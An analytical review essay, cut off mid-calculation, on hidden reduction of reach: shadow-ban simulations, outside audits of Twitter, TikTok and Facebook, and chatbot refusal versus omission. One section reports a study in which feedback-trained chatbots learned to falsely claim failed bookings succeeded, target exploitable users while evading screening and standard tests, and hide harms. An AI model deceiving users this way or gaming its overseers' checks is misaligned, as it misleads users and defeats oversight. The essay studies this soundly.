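In *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, Chen and Zaman (2024) asked whether a platform could move opinions in a chosen direction just by limiting who sees whose posts. They used data from two Twitter networks, one about the 2016 American election and one about the Gilets Jaunes protests in France, to simulate a year of posting by 30,000 users in each. An algorithm decided each day which posts to hide from which followers, and on average it could hide no more than 5% of what people would have seen.

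| Aim | US election | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise average opinion | 9% higher | 12% higher |
| Bring opinions together | 7% less spread | 23% less spread |
| Drive opinions apart | 40% more spread | 60% more spread |

Each figure is the difference from the same simulation without shadow bans. When the aim was to raise support for the Gilets Jaunes, the algorithm at first restricted the movement's supporters at nearly three times the rate of its opponents. A journalist who counted restricted accounts would have concluded that the platform was biased against the movement.

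The algorithm blocked any post that would lower a reader's support, which could include a mild supporter's post shown to a strong supporter. So in the American network, the restriction rates for the two parties were almost equal, even though the aim was to move opinion towards Donald Trump.

Chen and Zaman did not program the algorithm to look neutral or penalise it for being noticed. The neutral appearance was a by-product of the most effective policy. This is good evidence that influence can be hidden without anyone intending to hide it, but not that the optimisation favoured secrecy, because the algorithm would have chosen the same policy if everyone had been watching. The researchers also chose the opinion target themselves. An algorithm that maximises engagement would pursue that target only if those opinions happened to produce more engagement.

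The size of the effect depends on an assumption about how posts change minds. In the simulation, each post moves a reader slightly towards its author's opinion if they already roughly agree. Real readers may respond differently. A shadow ban also can't move anyone to an opinion more extreme than those already in the network.

### A chatbot that learned to hide errors

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the whole argument in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of ratings, they adjusted the models being trained to make well-rated answers more likely.

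In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried yet, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

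All four premises hold in the booking example. The ratings were the score, bad news lowered them, users could object only to errors they knew about, and the chatbot could say other things. It began as a safety-trained model that showed almost no problematic behaviour, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then used another model to screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault. Penalising visible misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it, though the screening did reduce harmful behaviour in several settings.

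When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users, gave them harmful advice, and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two with such users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe some of the feedback as unrealistic, particularly in the setting about harmful choices. They argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users reward bad behaviour. Developers may also come to rely on simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of misalignment among language models that compete for audiences, points to growing evidence that training on simulated users is promising.

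### Where the argument can fail

The same training made the chatbot's behaviour more conspicuous in other settings. It learned to agree strongly with whatever political views users seemed to hold, however extreme, and to encourage users who wanted approval for violence or drug use. Users rewarded this agreement, so training did not lead the chatbot to hide it, as it had with the errors that users punished. Optimisation favours concealment only for things that people would object to if they saw them.

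Feeds that maximise engagement often reward whatever is easiest to notice, because people have to notice a post before they can like or share it. In 2018, Zuckerberg was concerned that posts just inside the rules got too much attention. The argument that optimising systems favour covert influence is strongest where a system is scored on how well it suppresses something, or where it does something its users would dislike.

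People who notice flattery sometimes resist it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who stopped conversing with it after noticing that it flattered them, and used it only for practical tasks. Many users believed that OpenAI had deliberately made the chatbot agreeable to keep them engaged, while others blamed its training or other users. If enough people withdraw, a system scored on conversation will score lower for obvious flattery, which favours subtler flattery. But only some users withdrew, and the study can't show whether this changed the model's training.

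Hidden methods can also be too weak to be worth using. In Chen and Zaman's simulations, hiding less than half of the posts between any two users had almost no effect on opinions, although hiding all of the posts on a few chosen links did shift them. Eight weeks of secret argument by a chatbot changed people's views about a tenth as much as one open conversation. In the formula, a secret measure with an effect of 10 instead of 60 beats removal only if the loss from backlash exceeds 112.5. At that level, removal is no longer worth doing, so the company is choosing between a weak secret measure and doing nothing.

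Researchers therefore need to know how often a system uses manipulative methods and how well those methods work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. A model that often uses hidden methods but rarely succeeds would gain little from them if it were scored on outcomes, though it might keep using them if its training rewarded the attempt.

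Backlash may also harm a company less than the argument assumes. Most removals get no publicity, and even well-known influencers lost attention after platforms banned them. If B in the example is usually below 50, a company that maximises V will keep removing posts openly.

### Refusal and omission in chatbots

A chatbot can refuse to answer, which is like removal and which the user sees at once, or it can answer but leave something out, which is like reduced reach.

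Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate ways a chatbot could handle a doubtful request. These included a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered related information, and a deliberately vague answer that withheld anything usable without saying so. The vague answer lowered ratings by less than half as much as the flat refusal did, on measures such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again.

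People may have liked the vague answers for the information in them, and not because the refusal was hidden. But participants rated the vague answers higher than open refusals that also offered related information. This suggests that refusing openly lowered ratings somewhat, though the two kinds of answer also differed in content. Participants were playing assigned roles and rated single answers written in advance, so they had little chance to discover later that something was missing.

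The argument predicts that chatbots trained on ratings like these would often give vague answers, but the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely did. They also tested six models that score answers, including some that developers widely use in place of human judges during training. The scoring models often ranked the vague answer last among the refusals. The training signal did not reflect users' irritation, so that irritation could not push the chatbots towards concealment.

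A developer can change how a model withholds content by changing what it rewards. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpfulness within those limits. The model shifted from hard refusals towards redirections and partial answers, and human raters preferred the results. OpenAI chose this method openly and for safety reasons. A partial answer is covert only if it gives the user no sign that something is missing, so fewer refusals don't by themselves show more secrecy.

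Measuring omission is harder than counting refusals, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used other models' answers as the standard. They analysed 156,486 answers in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They counted an omission when a model left out something, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description had mentioned.

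They found that models tended either to refuse to answer or to leave out information, and rarely did much of both. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left out information about them. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more often when the politician was Chinese. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian.

The results on omission for China are uncertain. Enough models agreed on an accusation for only nine of the 57 Chinese figures. Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than most, which left less room to mention anything. Most of the models compared were Western, which may make non-Western models seem to omit more. Noels and colleagues stress that they usually can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

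The method also can't detect an omission that several models share. When all 14 models describe someone, the method counts leaving out a fact as an omission only if at least 12 of them mention it. If three leave it out, only 11 (79%) mention it, and the method records no omission.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average when they replied. An answer from one described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps the online space clean, and did not mention the Great Firewall. An answer from another described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

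Pan and Xu argue that a chatbot's reply, even an apology or a false answer, makes suppression less obvious than a deleted page does. That is true of omissions and false answers, but a user who gets a refusal knows that the chatbot has withheld something. If Chinese developers had mainly wanted to avoid users' resentment, they would have had reason to refuse less and omit more. They also have to satisfy a regulator that audits how chatbots answer sensitive questions and can fine companies or shut them down. A refusal is safe in an audit even if it annoys the user. Pan and Xu's study is observational, so it can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, but the high refusal rates suggest that developers gave little weight to users' resistance in what they optimised for.

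Two studies that tested Baidu's models don't establish whether the models have moved from refusal to quieter methods. Ernie Bot refused 32% of Pan and Xu's questions in 2023, while the later model tested by Noels and colleagues seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians. The difference may come from the questions, because Pan and Xu asked about censored events and dissidents, while Noels and colleagues asked for descriptions of well-known political figures. Settling this would require putting the same questions to successive versions.

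A score that counts only refusals can also favour omission. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as explicit refusal and excludes selective omission. That is reasonable for one study, since refusals are much easier to identify. But a developer that judged its models by such a count could improve the result by replacing refusals with evasive answers that tell users no more.

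Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include material the answer omits. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers to find such omissions. This comparison can't detect material that is missing from both. Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback also distorted their models' reasoning, which usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

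Developers can instead ask a model to be open. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses in training that describes its intentions for its model Claude. According to the passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. It need not give its reasons, but it should not present a deliberately worse answer as its best.

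This is like a platform telling an author that their post has been restricted without explaining how it detected the post. In the cost model, it is a compulsory notice rule. It removes the advantage of quietly omitting something only if training penalises the omission, so the people or models grading the answers have to recognise when an answer is deliberately holding something back rather than merely incomplete.

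## Detecting hidden reduction from outside the platform

Outside researchers can look for signs of restrictions that a company does not disclose. They have five main methods, but none reveals the score a post would have had without a penalty.

| Method | What researchers observe | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | Whether an account appears in search, suggestions or replies | That it was missing there at that moment | Downranking, and the reason |
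| Public counts | Views of each post, or reactions to it | That some posts get less attention than others | Whether the platform or the audience caused the gap |
| Test account | The feed of an account the researchers control | What the platform shows a user with that history | What real people see |
| Donated data | The accounts people follow, or the posts in their feeds | What people could have seen, or did see | Why a post was missing |
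| Browser tool | A feed on its way to the user's screen | How a different order affects readers | Posts the platform had already left out |

### Testing whether an account appears

In a direct probe, a researcher searches for an account by its exact name. If the account exists but the search doesn't return it, its visibility is restricted. Anyone can check the result by repeating the search.

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) probed more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020 for *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. They looked for accounts missing from search suggestions or search results, and for tweets that other people could not see in a conversation. They started from four groups of users and worked outwards to the accounts those users had interacted with. The share of accounts with at least one restriction was 2.34% around randomly chosen users, 1.97% around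 known bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

These figures may be too low, because the probes detect only three kinds of restriction, and demotion of tweets isn't one of them. The probes also don't show whether Twitter had told the account's owner about a restriction.

Twitter had attributed some missing accounts to bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues tested this explanation by assuming that a bug would affect every account with the same probability. Among 703 accounts around one user, a random bug should have restricted about 16, but about 319 (45.4%) were restricted. Across the random sample, an account with a restricted neighbour was nearly four times as likely as average to be restricted.

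This is convincing evidence against a bug that affects users evenly, but a bug could also affect people who share a language or post in the same way. The clusters also don't prove that Twitter penalized people for their connections, since people who interact with each other tend to behave alike.

The researchers also trained a model to predict from public profile data whether an account was restricted. It was right 80.6% of the time on a test set in which about half the accounts were restricted, and they suggested that websites that check for restrictions might one day use such predictions instead of probes. That would work badly on ordinary users, because only about 234 in 10,000 would be restricted. If the model were right 80.6% of the time about both kinds of account, it would flag 189 restricted accounts and about 1,895 unrestricted ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct.

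A single round of probes also can't show how long restrictions last. *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) analysed about 25,000 American Twitter accounts at several points in 2020 and 2021. It found that shadow bans were relatively rare and more likely for accounts that behaved like bots. An earlier summary of the project, *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), reported that 6.2% of 41,092 accounts had been restricted at least once in six rounds of tests.

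That 6.2% is compatible with the French study's 2.34% because it counts accounts restricted at any of several times and includes a fourth type of restriction, hiding replies until readers click "show more replies". If Twitter restricted a different 2% of accounts at each of three times, the total would reach 6% even though only 2% were restricted at any one time.

The causes of shadow bans are less clear. The 2021 summary lists incivility as a predictor, but its estimates show that uncivil accounts were less likely to be missing from search. A later poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), reports that hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride were linked to bans in 2020 but not in 2021. Twitter may have changed its rules, or people who used those hashtags in 2020 may have been posting unusually often, since frequent posting also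 predicted restrictions.

### What view counts show

View counts can reveal downranking, which probes miss, but a post can also get few views because few people care about it. In *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024, final version 2026), Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues analysed more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election. To allow for an author's popularity, they divided each tweet's views by the author's number of followers and called the result a p-score. A tweet with 5,000 views from an account with 100,000 followers scores 0.05.

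With all link types combined, tweets without a link scored about eight times as high as tweets with one in the Ukraine data, and four times as high in the election data. The table gives the median for each type.

| The tweet contains | Ukraine | US election |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| A link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| A link to another social network | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| A link to other Twitter content | 0.097 | 0.029 |
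| A link to any other website | 0.036 | 0.014 |

Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm penalised tweets with links to outside websites. They consider a lack of reader interest an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared in both debates and for every kind of link, whether or not the source was reliable.

A penalty on outside links would produce such a gap, but it doesn't explain the whole table. Links to other Twitter content keep readers on the platform, yet tweets with such links scored only about 40% as high as tweets with none in the Ukraine debate and about half as high in the election debate. In the Ukraine data, links to rival social networks also did better than links to news outlets, although a company trying to keep its users would have more reason to penalise its rivals.

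Part of the gap may come from who posts links. One account that was prominent among the lowest-scoring election tweets posted 38 times a day and put links in 97.5% of its posts. Followers may skip most posts from such an account even if the algorithm treats it normally. Comparing posts with and without links by the same author would remove the effect of who is posting.

The score is also higher for small accounts if views grow more slowly than followers. An account with 100 times as many followers but only 29 times as many views would score 71% lower, even if the platform hasn't penalised it. If news outlets have more followers than most users, this would widen the gap.

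Even if the ranking caused the entire gap, the platform may not have penalized links deliberately. Someone who clicks through to an article may never return to like the tweet, so a model trained on reactions could learn to score links low.

### Differences between accounts and communities

The study also compared individual accounts. The Russian state broadcaster RT had a median score of 0.007, compared with 0.084 for the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet of similar popularity. People who saw the two outlets' tweets shared them at similar rates, so Galeazzi and colleagues think it likely that Twitter reduced RT's visibility. Donald Trump's median was 0.132 and Kamala Harris's was 0.030, even though people were less likely to share a tweet they saw from Trump than one they saw from Harris.

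Twitter may well have treated these accounts differently, but the scores don't prove it. An account also scores low if many of its followers no longer use the platform, or live in countries where it is blocked. Trump's posts may have drawn more readers who didn't follow him. The study had 223 tweets by Trump and 467 by Harris, but it still compares two people, who differ in many ways besides how the algorithm treats them.

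Opposing communities had similar visibility scores. The median was 0.049 for Trump's supporters and 0.048 for his opponents. Among people discussing Ukraine, it was 0.118 for supporters of military aid and 0.136 for opponents. An account's score was also almost unrelated to the scores of accounts that replied to it or retweeted it.

This is compatible with the clusters of restricted accounts that probes found in 2020, because a median hardly moves if a platform hides 2% of a community's accounts. The view counts are evidence against a broad penalty on either side, but not against restrictions on small groups within a side.

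### Following public counts over time

Researchers can control for some differences between accounts by following the same accounts for years. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations, which drew 7.9 billion reactions, and used reactions as a stand-in for views. For comparison, they collected posts by 21 pages that don't publish news, such as Walmart's and Netflix's.

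Between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was giving news and politics less prominence, reactions to news posts fell by about 78% on average, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. Relative to those pages, reactions to news fell by about 88%. News organisations had not posted less, and reactions to news began to recover around the time Meta reversed its policy in January 2025.

This is much stronger evidence than Accountable Tech's before-and-after comparison of five Instagram accounts. Talaga and colleagues found no similar decline on other social networks, and visits to a subset of the news outlets' websites stayed fairly stable, so a general fall in interest in news is a less likely explanation. Any other explanation would have to account for both the fall and the recovery.

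The researchers also knew roughly when to look, because Meta had announced its main changes. Their statistical method could find breaks in a trend without being given dates, and it found 11, but without an announcement it would be harder to tell whether a break came from the algorithm or from the news.

### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

A large dataset can make a chance difference look certain. Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated this in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (July 2026), which tested whether TikTok suppressed one side in debates about Trump, Israel and Palestine, and American immigration enforcement. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides and recorded the public counts on 2,753 videos every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026, collecting 556,946 observations.

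They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers, and the size of a gap by Cliff's delta. If you pick one account at random from each side, delta is the chance that the first has more reach minus the chance that the second does. A delta of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every account on the first side has more reach than every account on the other. In the table, a positive delta means that the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side had more reach. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.

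| What counts as one observation | Trump | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| An hourly reading | p too small for the computer to represent | p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| A video | delta 0.40, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | delta 0.24, p = 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| An account | delta 0.08, p = 0.71 | delta 0.06, p = 0.81 |

When the researchers gave each account a single value, they found no evidence that TikTok was suppressing anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos, although suppression seemed almost certain when they pooled the hourly readings.

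The pooled test is flawed because it treats repeated readings of the same video as independent evidence, an error statisticians call pseudoreplication. A video with 10,000 views at noon will have about 10,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds little new information.

The design effect measures how much repetition there is. If each video has m readings on average, and r is how alike those readings are on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

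Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The 940 videos on the three topics had 173,050 readings in total, so m is about 184. With r at 0.98, the design effect is 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing 173,050 by 180 shows that the readings carry only as much information as about 960 independent videos.

Even 960 overstates the sample size for comparing political sides, because videos by the same account share an audience and a style. The Trump comparison had 31 accounts and the Israel and Palestine comparison had 25. Counting each account once also stops a few accounts that post often from dominating the result, which may be why the gap for Trump shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08.

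Ibrahim and Girmay checked two statistical tests by randomly assigning the accounts to sides thousands of times. Any difference between the sides was then due to chance, so a sound test should have shown a significant gap about 5% of the time. The test that compared accounts showed one 4% of the time, but the test that pooled hourly readings showed one 95% of the time.

Others have made similar mistakes with less data. The paper criticises a widely circulated report that compared total posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram without adjusting for the platforms' ages or audiences. In another analysis of videos about Gaza, pro-Palestinian videos averaged nearly five times as many views as pro-Israeli ones but had a lower median. A few very popular videos had raised the average, so which side seemed ahead depended on whether the average or the median was used.

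### Size, age and language

The pro-Palestinian accounts also had more followers, with a median of 274,000 compared with 75,000 for the pro-Israeli ones. On this topic, views hardly rose with the number of followers. If an account of each size got 50,000 views, the larger one would have 182 views per 1,000 followers and the smaller one 667. The larger account would seem suppressed even though its video got just as many views.

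The pro-Israeli videos also had more time to collect views. When the researchers first recorded the videos, half of the pro-Israeli ones had been up for at least 128 hours, while half of the pro-Palestinian ones had been up for under an hour. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, which few people in the United States understand, while pro-Israeli accounts posted almost nothing in Arabic.

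Adjusting for followers and age did not reveal a reliable gap on any topic, and neither did comparing only English videos about Israel and Palestine. These checks make it less likely that differences in followers, age or language were hiding a large penalty, but they can't rule out a small one.

### What the TikTok audit cannot exclude

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that TikTok treats both sides equally. With 95% confidence, delta for reach lies between −0.34 and 0.49 for Trump and between −0.41 and 0.51 for Israel and Palestine. At 0.49, if one account were picked at random from each side, the account on the favoured side would have more reach about three-quarters of the time. If the true delta were 0.5, the test would have had only a 63% to 70% chance of detecting it.

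Ibrahim and Girmay say they found no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression, but a penalty that mattered a great deal to the people posting could still fit within these ranges. Suppose views per follower are lognormally distributed, with about a third of accounts differing from the median by more than a factor of 4.5. If TikTok halved the reach of every account on one side, delta would be only about 0.26, which the audit could easily have missed.

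The comparison also can't detect a penalty that affects both sides equally, such as a lower score for all political videos. And since each account counts once, it could miss a penalty on only a few of an account's posts.

The one clear difference the audit found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos received more likes, shares and saves per view, with deltas of 0.51 and 0.64. The researchers think this shows that the test can detect large differences, and that an engaged audience explains the result better than suppression does.

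If TikTok rewards reactions, videos that provoke more of them should get more reach, so equal reach might hide a penalty. That interpretation is reasonable but not the only one, because restricting a video can also raise its reactions per view. Suppose 1,000 followers see a video and 100 like it, a rate of 10%. If TikTok also showed it to 9,000 strangers and 180 of them liked it, the rate would fall to 2.8%.

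### A protocol for audits from outside

The researchers also analysed their data in 24 ways that they considered defensible. Nineteen gave a significant result, and the results didn't all favour the same side. They propose five rules to make it harder to find a shadow ban by choosing the right analysis:

1. Compare independent units, and report the design effect and the effective sample size before pooling anything.
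2. State what the independent unit is. If the suspected penalty applies to posts, use a model that allows for posts by the same account being alike.
3. Adjust for account size, the age of posts, language and region before blaming a political position.
4. Register the planned analyses in advance, and publish the results of all reasonable alternatives.
5. Report how large an effect the study could have detected, and claim no more than that. Leave claims about causes to randomised experiments on the platform.

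The link study falls short on some of these. Its significance tests count each tweet separately, although many come from the same accounts, and it did not match authors who post links with authors who don't. A fourfold to eightfold gap across millions of tweets is very unlikely to be chance, so repeated authors matter less here than they did on TikTok. The main uncertainty is what caused the gap.

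Because the rules favour caution, audits that follow them can miss mild penalties. A platform could apply one for years without any outside audit having enough accounts to detect it. Auditors would need to add accounts, since more hourly readings wouldn't help.

### What users see

Counts show how a post did overall but not who saw it. Researchers can create test accounts to find out what the platform shows a particular kind of user. For instance, comparing two accounts that differ only in whom they follow shows how much that choice changes the feed.

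A review by Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (2025), describes a study that used test accounts before the German election of February 2025. X, TikTok and Instagram all showed nonpartisan accounts more right-wing than left-wing content. This doesn't show that the platforms reduced the reach of left-wing posts, because right-wing posts might have been more numerous or drawn more reactions. Test accounts need the same statistical care as public counts, since 100 accounts that each see 1,000 posts are 100 observations, not 100,000.

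Real users can donate their own data instead. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) obtained the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, then collected 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. About 18% of the content these people could have seen was political. But the data don't include which posts Facebook put in anyone's feed, which is also needed to detect a reduction.

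For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used a browser extension, installed by several hundred X users, to save the first 100 posts in each user's algorithmic feed and the first 100 in their chronological one. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which had each participant use both of X's feeds for a week, also found that the algorithm reduced the amount of news people saw.

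This shows that X's algorithm gives people less news than a chronological feed would. It fits the lower view counts for posts with links, but it doesn't establish that the algorithm penalises news. As noted earlier, chronological order favours frequent posters, including many news outlets. If a newspaper posts 50 times a day and a friend posts once, the newspaper takes up 50 of the 51 places. Any algorithm that gave the friend more prominence would seem to demote news.

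### Experiments that outsiders can run

Researchers can randomise what people see without a platform's permission. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect.

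The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after switching it off. The researchers think this may help explain the difference, though people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently. If the researchers are right, a test that only switches an algorithm off can wrongly suggest that it never had any influence.

The 0.12 effect is about three and a half times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot, although the two studies measured different attitudes. Reduced reach alone can't account for the 0.12, because the algorithm also adds posts from accounts that users don't follow.

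Experiments with a browser extension can isolate the effect of demotion. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, explains that the extension captures the feed before the user sees it, a model rescores the posts, and the browser displays them in the new order.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. For one group, a language model found posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them far down the feed. This cut exposure to such posts by 91%. After a week, this group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 0-to-100 scale, than a control group whose feeds were unchanged. In a parallel experiment, people who saw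 more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder.

The eight-week chatbot experiment left open whether missing posts can change what readers think. In the extension experiment, demotion alone changed how people felt about their opponents. Most participants (74.2%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, but that figure includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice, so it doesn't show exactly how many people overlooked the demotion.

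The effects may be smaller over a longer period and with other rankings. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feed or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the normal feed there. Some alternatives added or replaced posts, so the average does not isolate the effect of demotion.

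Researchers can use these tools to measure how a different order affects readers, but not to find what the platform has already hidden. The extension receives only the posts that X has selected. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to the rest, so to add hostile posts to a feed, they had to take them from other participants' feeds.

Authors can run a different kind of experiment by randomising a feature of their own posts. Suppose a newspaper tosses a coin before each of its next 200 posts on X to decide whether to include a link. If the posts with links get a quarter as many views as those without, the links are very likely the cause, since only chance decided which posts had one. This would avoid the main weakness of the large link study, because all the posts have the same author. But the newspaper still couldn't tell whether X penalises links or shows those posts less because it predicts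 that people will react to them less.

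## Audits with access to platform records and experiments

A newspaper can test whether X penalises its links by randomising them, but X can look this up in its own records. A platform's logs can hold a post's score before and after a penalty, along with the label that caused the change. Ibrahim and Girmay, who used public view counts to audit TikTok, accept that only such logs could separate the algorithm's decisions from the audience's behaviour.

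Auditors can use logs to confirm that a penalty exists, but not to measure how much it reduced reach. Suppose a platform halves the scores of 1,000 posts, which then average 400 views each, while its other posts average 1,000. The penalty might explain the whole 600-view gap, or readers might have ignored these posts anyway. The platform can test this with a holdback, as described earlier, by sparing a random half of the 1,000 posts from the penalty. If the spared posts average 500 views and the penalized ones still average 400, the penalty accounts for only about 100 views of the gap.

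Outside researchers can randomise what a browser displays, but not which penalties a platform applies. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's CSMaP research centre, notes that real-world experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Twitter and Meta have each taken part in a large experiment of this kind.

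### Twitter users without a ranked feed

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. The team included Twitter employees and used the company's records of what each person saw. It counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The measure of amplification was:

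Amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw the tweets ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

If 6% of the ranked group and 4% of the chronological group saw a party's tweets, the amplification is 50%.

The researchers examined 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing rival. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

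But when the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be right, because politicians in the same party may share an audience. Suppose two politicians both reach the same 100 people in the chronological group, and each reaches 200 in a ranked group of equal size. Each politician's amplification is 100%. If they reach the same 200 people, their party's amplification is also 100%. If they reach two separate sets of 200, the party's audience grows from 100 to 400, and its amplification is 300%. Auditors therefore need to decide in advance whether they are testing for unequal treatment of politicians or of parties.

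Some politicians had negative amplification, meaning the ranked timeline showed their tweets to fewer people than the chronological one did. As with news on X, this doesn't prove that Twitter applied a penalty, because the ranking system may have predicted that people would like other tweets more. To distinguish the two, Twitter would need to compare two groups of users whose ranking systems were identical except that one had no penalty.

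The groups also influenced each other, because people with the chronological timeline saw tweets that people with the ranked timeline had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

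Meta worked with outside academics on a series of studies of the 2020 American election. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the academics were independent and the company did not pay them. In one of these studies, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The experiment involved 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

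People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. The study concluded that algorithms might not be the root cause of trends such as growing polarisation.

That conclusion is cautious, but the experiment gives it only limited support. The experiment only took people off the algorithm, and it changed only a small share of the country's feeds. The seven-week experiment on X suggests that a test that only takes people off the algorithm can miss influence that persists afterwards. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind randomised experiments can easily fail on social media, especially when researchers study effects on a whole society. If everyone had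 a chronological feed, newspapers and politicians would probably change what they post, and an experiment on a few thousand people can't capture that.

### A ranking that changed during the study

The ranked feed also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, emergency changes to Facebook's feed meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible around the election. The people who kept the ranked feed were supposed to represent normal conditions, but these measures altered their feed for much of the study.

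Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected that figure. Set the chronological feed's share at 100, so that the ranked feed averaged 59.1. The measures applied on 51 of the study's 91 days, if they began on 3 November. Let x be the ranked feed's share without them:

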